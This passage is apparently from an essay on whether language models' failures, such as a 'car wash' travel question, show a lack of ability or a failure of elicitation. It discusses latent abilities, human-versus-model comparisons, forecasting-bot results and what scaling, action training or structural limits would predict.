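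A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as aimed at X.

Background conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software. An output counts as aimed at X if it changes when something relevant to X changes, but not when something irrelevant changes. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not.

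Applied to the car wash, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Let X be choosing a way to travel that serves the purpose of the trip.
2. Given the plain question, the model's answer mostly follows the distance. The answer is therefore not best explained as aimed at X, and its failure does not count against the ability.
3. Suppose that a different prompt makes the model state the task first. It then recommends driving to wash the car and walking to buy a gift card.
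4. Under that prompt its answers are aimed at X, and they succeed.
5. So the model can do X, and the plain question failed to elicit the ability.

Critics reply that this removes the problem only by definition. They say the user wants a model that takes the car into account without help, and a prompt that makes it do so supplies the step the model missed. The conditional analysis can accommodate this objection because it distinguishes a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. If users will type the plain question and nothing in the product adds a reminder, the model lacks the ability in that deployment, even if it shows the ability in a laboratory.

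The two sides are therefore partly talking about different abilities. If competent action includes responding to what a situation leaves unstated, the critics are right about which ability matters. A developer could still build a general reminder into the product, and the system would deserve credit for the result as long as the reminder did not name the specific constraint. But general instructions of this kind barely helped on Li and colleagues' paired questions, which suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

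*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard by averaging a model's performance over many questions and wordings. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time with one wording and 20% with each of nine others. Its average is only 27.5%, even though it is reliable with the first wording. The paper calls an ability latent if prompting or direct changes to the network's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. One failure is not enough to tell whether an ability is latent or absent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since unclear wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it.

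The line between latent and absent abilities is also unclear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks a model almost never solves, tasks it solves reliably, and tasks in between, where results vary from one attempt to the next. It examines whether RL gives models new skills or improves the basic steps they already have. This is hard to tell from results alone, because small gains on each step of a long task can look like a new ability.

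In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models, without examples, and asked for text that followed rules rarely or never found in real languages. The models tended to move in the direction the rules required, though often imperfectly. The researchers suggest that one bottleneck may be control over which patterns govern the output, rather than a lack of knowledge. In the car wash question, the familiar link between short distances and walking would override the purpose of the trip. Supporters of the elicitation view take this to mean that the knowledge is already there, while critics see that kind of control as what competent action consists of.

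### Comparing models with people

People also say one thing and do another. In Huang and colleagues' ValAct-15k study, people's professed values predicted their choices only slightly better than models' professed values predicted theirs. A critic who treats every inconsistency in a model as proof that it understands nothing would have to conclude the same about people.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips of performance but expect models to be nearly perfect. The remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions.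 Firestone describes an experiment using images that look meaningless to people but that a network had given labels such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from a short list of such labels, as the network did, they tended to choose the same label as the network.

Researchers can also set the human standard too low. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study that compared ChatGPT with doctors who had answered 195 questions on Reddit. Raters called 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22% of the doctors'. Doctors may give better answers in their own clinics than on a public forum. An employer deciding whether to use an agent should compare it with the person who would otherwise do the job, under the conditions of that job.

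Human inconsistency is a weak excuse for a model's when people do much better on the same task, or when the causes differ. Ryle filled his pipe against his own advice because he wanted to smoke, but temptation doesn't explain why a model tells someone to go to a car wash without their car. People's mistakes also vary more. In the car wash poll, 28.5% of people chose to walk. If five people answered independently with that error rate, a majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. Five copies of a model that always gives the wrong answer would be wrong every time, so asking the same model again wouldn't catch the mistake.

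Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that people can infer general competence from one impressive performance by a person, but not by a machine. Someone who can prove theorems, for example, can almost certainly run an errand. If Brooks is right, we should be just as cautious about inferring general incompetence from a model's failure, since a model that fails a simple errand may be excellent at something harder.

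### What caused the improvement?

Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that four drivers of recent progress have all kept working: pretraining, RL, computation at run time, and the scaffolding around agents. Commercial releases usually combine them.

Experiments could distinguish between these readings. Researchers would pretrain models of four sizes on the same mixture of text, then use RL to train a copy of each to act. They would test all eight models with short and long reasoning, and with a plain and a better harness, which makes 32 combinations. Each combination would face the same tasks twice, once to state the right action and once to take it, in separate runs so that the statement could not serve as a reminder. Only some of the tasks would be of kinds that the RL had covered. The researchers would also need to measure how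 often each model recognised that it was in a test.

The grid matters because the changes may work together. Here are made-up gaps, in percentage points, for four of the combinations.

| | No training on action | Training on action |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 30 |
| Large model | 38 | 10 |

Size alone narrows the gap by 2 points and training alone by 10, but together they narrow it by 30, which is 18 more than the sum of their separate effects. A company that made both changes at once might wrongly credit either one with the whole improvement.

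Several studies from 2025 and 2026 carried out parts of this design.

| | Compared sizes in one family | Compared with and without RL | Changed the harness or information | Measured statement and action together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues (running totals) | Yes | Only together with reasoning | Yes | No |
| Schmied and colleagues (buttons) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In one model |
| Wang and colleagues (GroundAct) | Yes | Only together with reasoning | Yes | No |
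| Yu and colleagues (robot arms) | Yes | No | No | No |

Schmied and colleagues came closest to filling in the grid. Repeating their paired measurement across a newer model family, with and without RL, would fill in most of it for one simple game, if the smaller models can do the calculation.

Comparisons between products give only rough hints. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems at predicting events. The specialised systems are usually built with forecasting harnesses, so specialisation appears to add about as much as six months of general progress. The estimate does not separate the effect of the harness from the effects of the specialists' other changes, and it applies only to forecasting.

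### Limits that models passed, and faults that return

Supporters of scaling point to a long record of people underestimating it. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. The general public's forecasts were also far too low. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. His own forecasts were also too slow.

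Forecasting is one example of a supposed limit on language models. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and thought they might be the wrong tool. He withdraws that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against professional forecasters, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

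| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the bots and the professionals widened over the first four seasons. By summer 2026 it was too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. This is a good reason not to infer a persistent failure from a few observations. It is weaker evidence about action, because a forecast is a statement, and making a good one doesn't show that a bot will act on it.

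The record also doesn't show that pretraining was the cause, since Todd's four drivers were all active. Someone can accept all of these surprises and still think that only training on action closes the gap.

Critics answer that the scores measure the wrong thing. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that carries over to other tasks, both because the method is limited and because particular tests are faulty. Critics can also point to new tests that reveal the same kind of fault. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified, and all the models missed the same 69. Of those, 62 had been falsified structurally, for example by leaving something out. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning, accepted a definition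 of "conversational" that no longer said the interaction was between the user and the system.

The paper suggests that some omissions are hard to detect regardless of scale, perhaps because a model with broad knowledge fills in what is missing. This explanation is plausible, and many people would probably do the same. It would mean that more knowledge can make this fault worse. But the 69 items are only those that no tested model got right, so they cannot show whether larger models overlooked fewer missing definitions overall.

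Both records are selective. Supporters remember the limits that models passed, while critics keep writing tests around what current models get wrong. SaliTrap did this openly, by rewriting requests until a strong model failed. A fairer test would use the same procedure to write a new set of questions every year, without trying them on any model first, and give each set to old and new models. If the fault is fading, newer models should outperform older ones on the new questions as well as the old.

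### What each position predicts

The three positions differ most clearly when researchers change one thing at a time.

| | Only size, text and compute grow | Same size, trained on action | Unfamiliar kinds of situation after that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale closes the gap | Gap falls towards zero | May fall sooner, but the training is not essential | Gap is small in large models, with or without the training |
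| Only training on action closes it | Gap persists | Gap closes | Gap stays small if the practice was varied enough |
| Structural limit | Gap may fall but levels off above zero | Gap falls for the kinds practised | Gap returns at every size |

The first column alone is a poor way to decide. Suppose that one gap will eventually reach zero and another will level off at 10 points. With N as the number of parameters in billions, they might follow

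g₁ = 40N^(−0.15) and g₂ = 10 + 30N^(−0.24)

| Parameters | g₁, heading for zero | g₂, heading for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 28 | 27 |
| 100 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 14 | 16 |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 13 |

Ordinary noise could hide these differences even at ten trillion parameters. The last column of the earlier table, about unfamiliar situations, is more useful because its predictions differ at existing model sizes.

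Another way to test these views is to remind models to consider what a task requires. If scale is enough, reminders should help less as models grow, because larger models will consider this anyway. If practice is what matters, reminders should help less with more training on action, even if model size stays fixed. If the structural view is right, trained models should need reminders again whenever the kind of situation changes. Researchers could test Broersen's version by training models of several sizes on something like his library of chess books.

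All this depends on deciding in advance what counts as an unfamiliar kind of situation. Otherwise, someone who believes in a structural limit can dismiss any success by calling the situation familiar, and someone who believes in training can blame any failure on too little variety in the training. Someone who believes in scale can likewise respond to any failure by waiting for a larger model.
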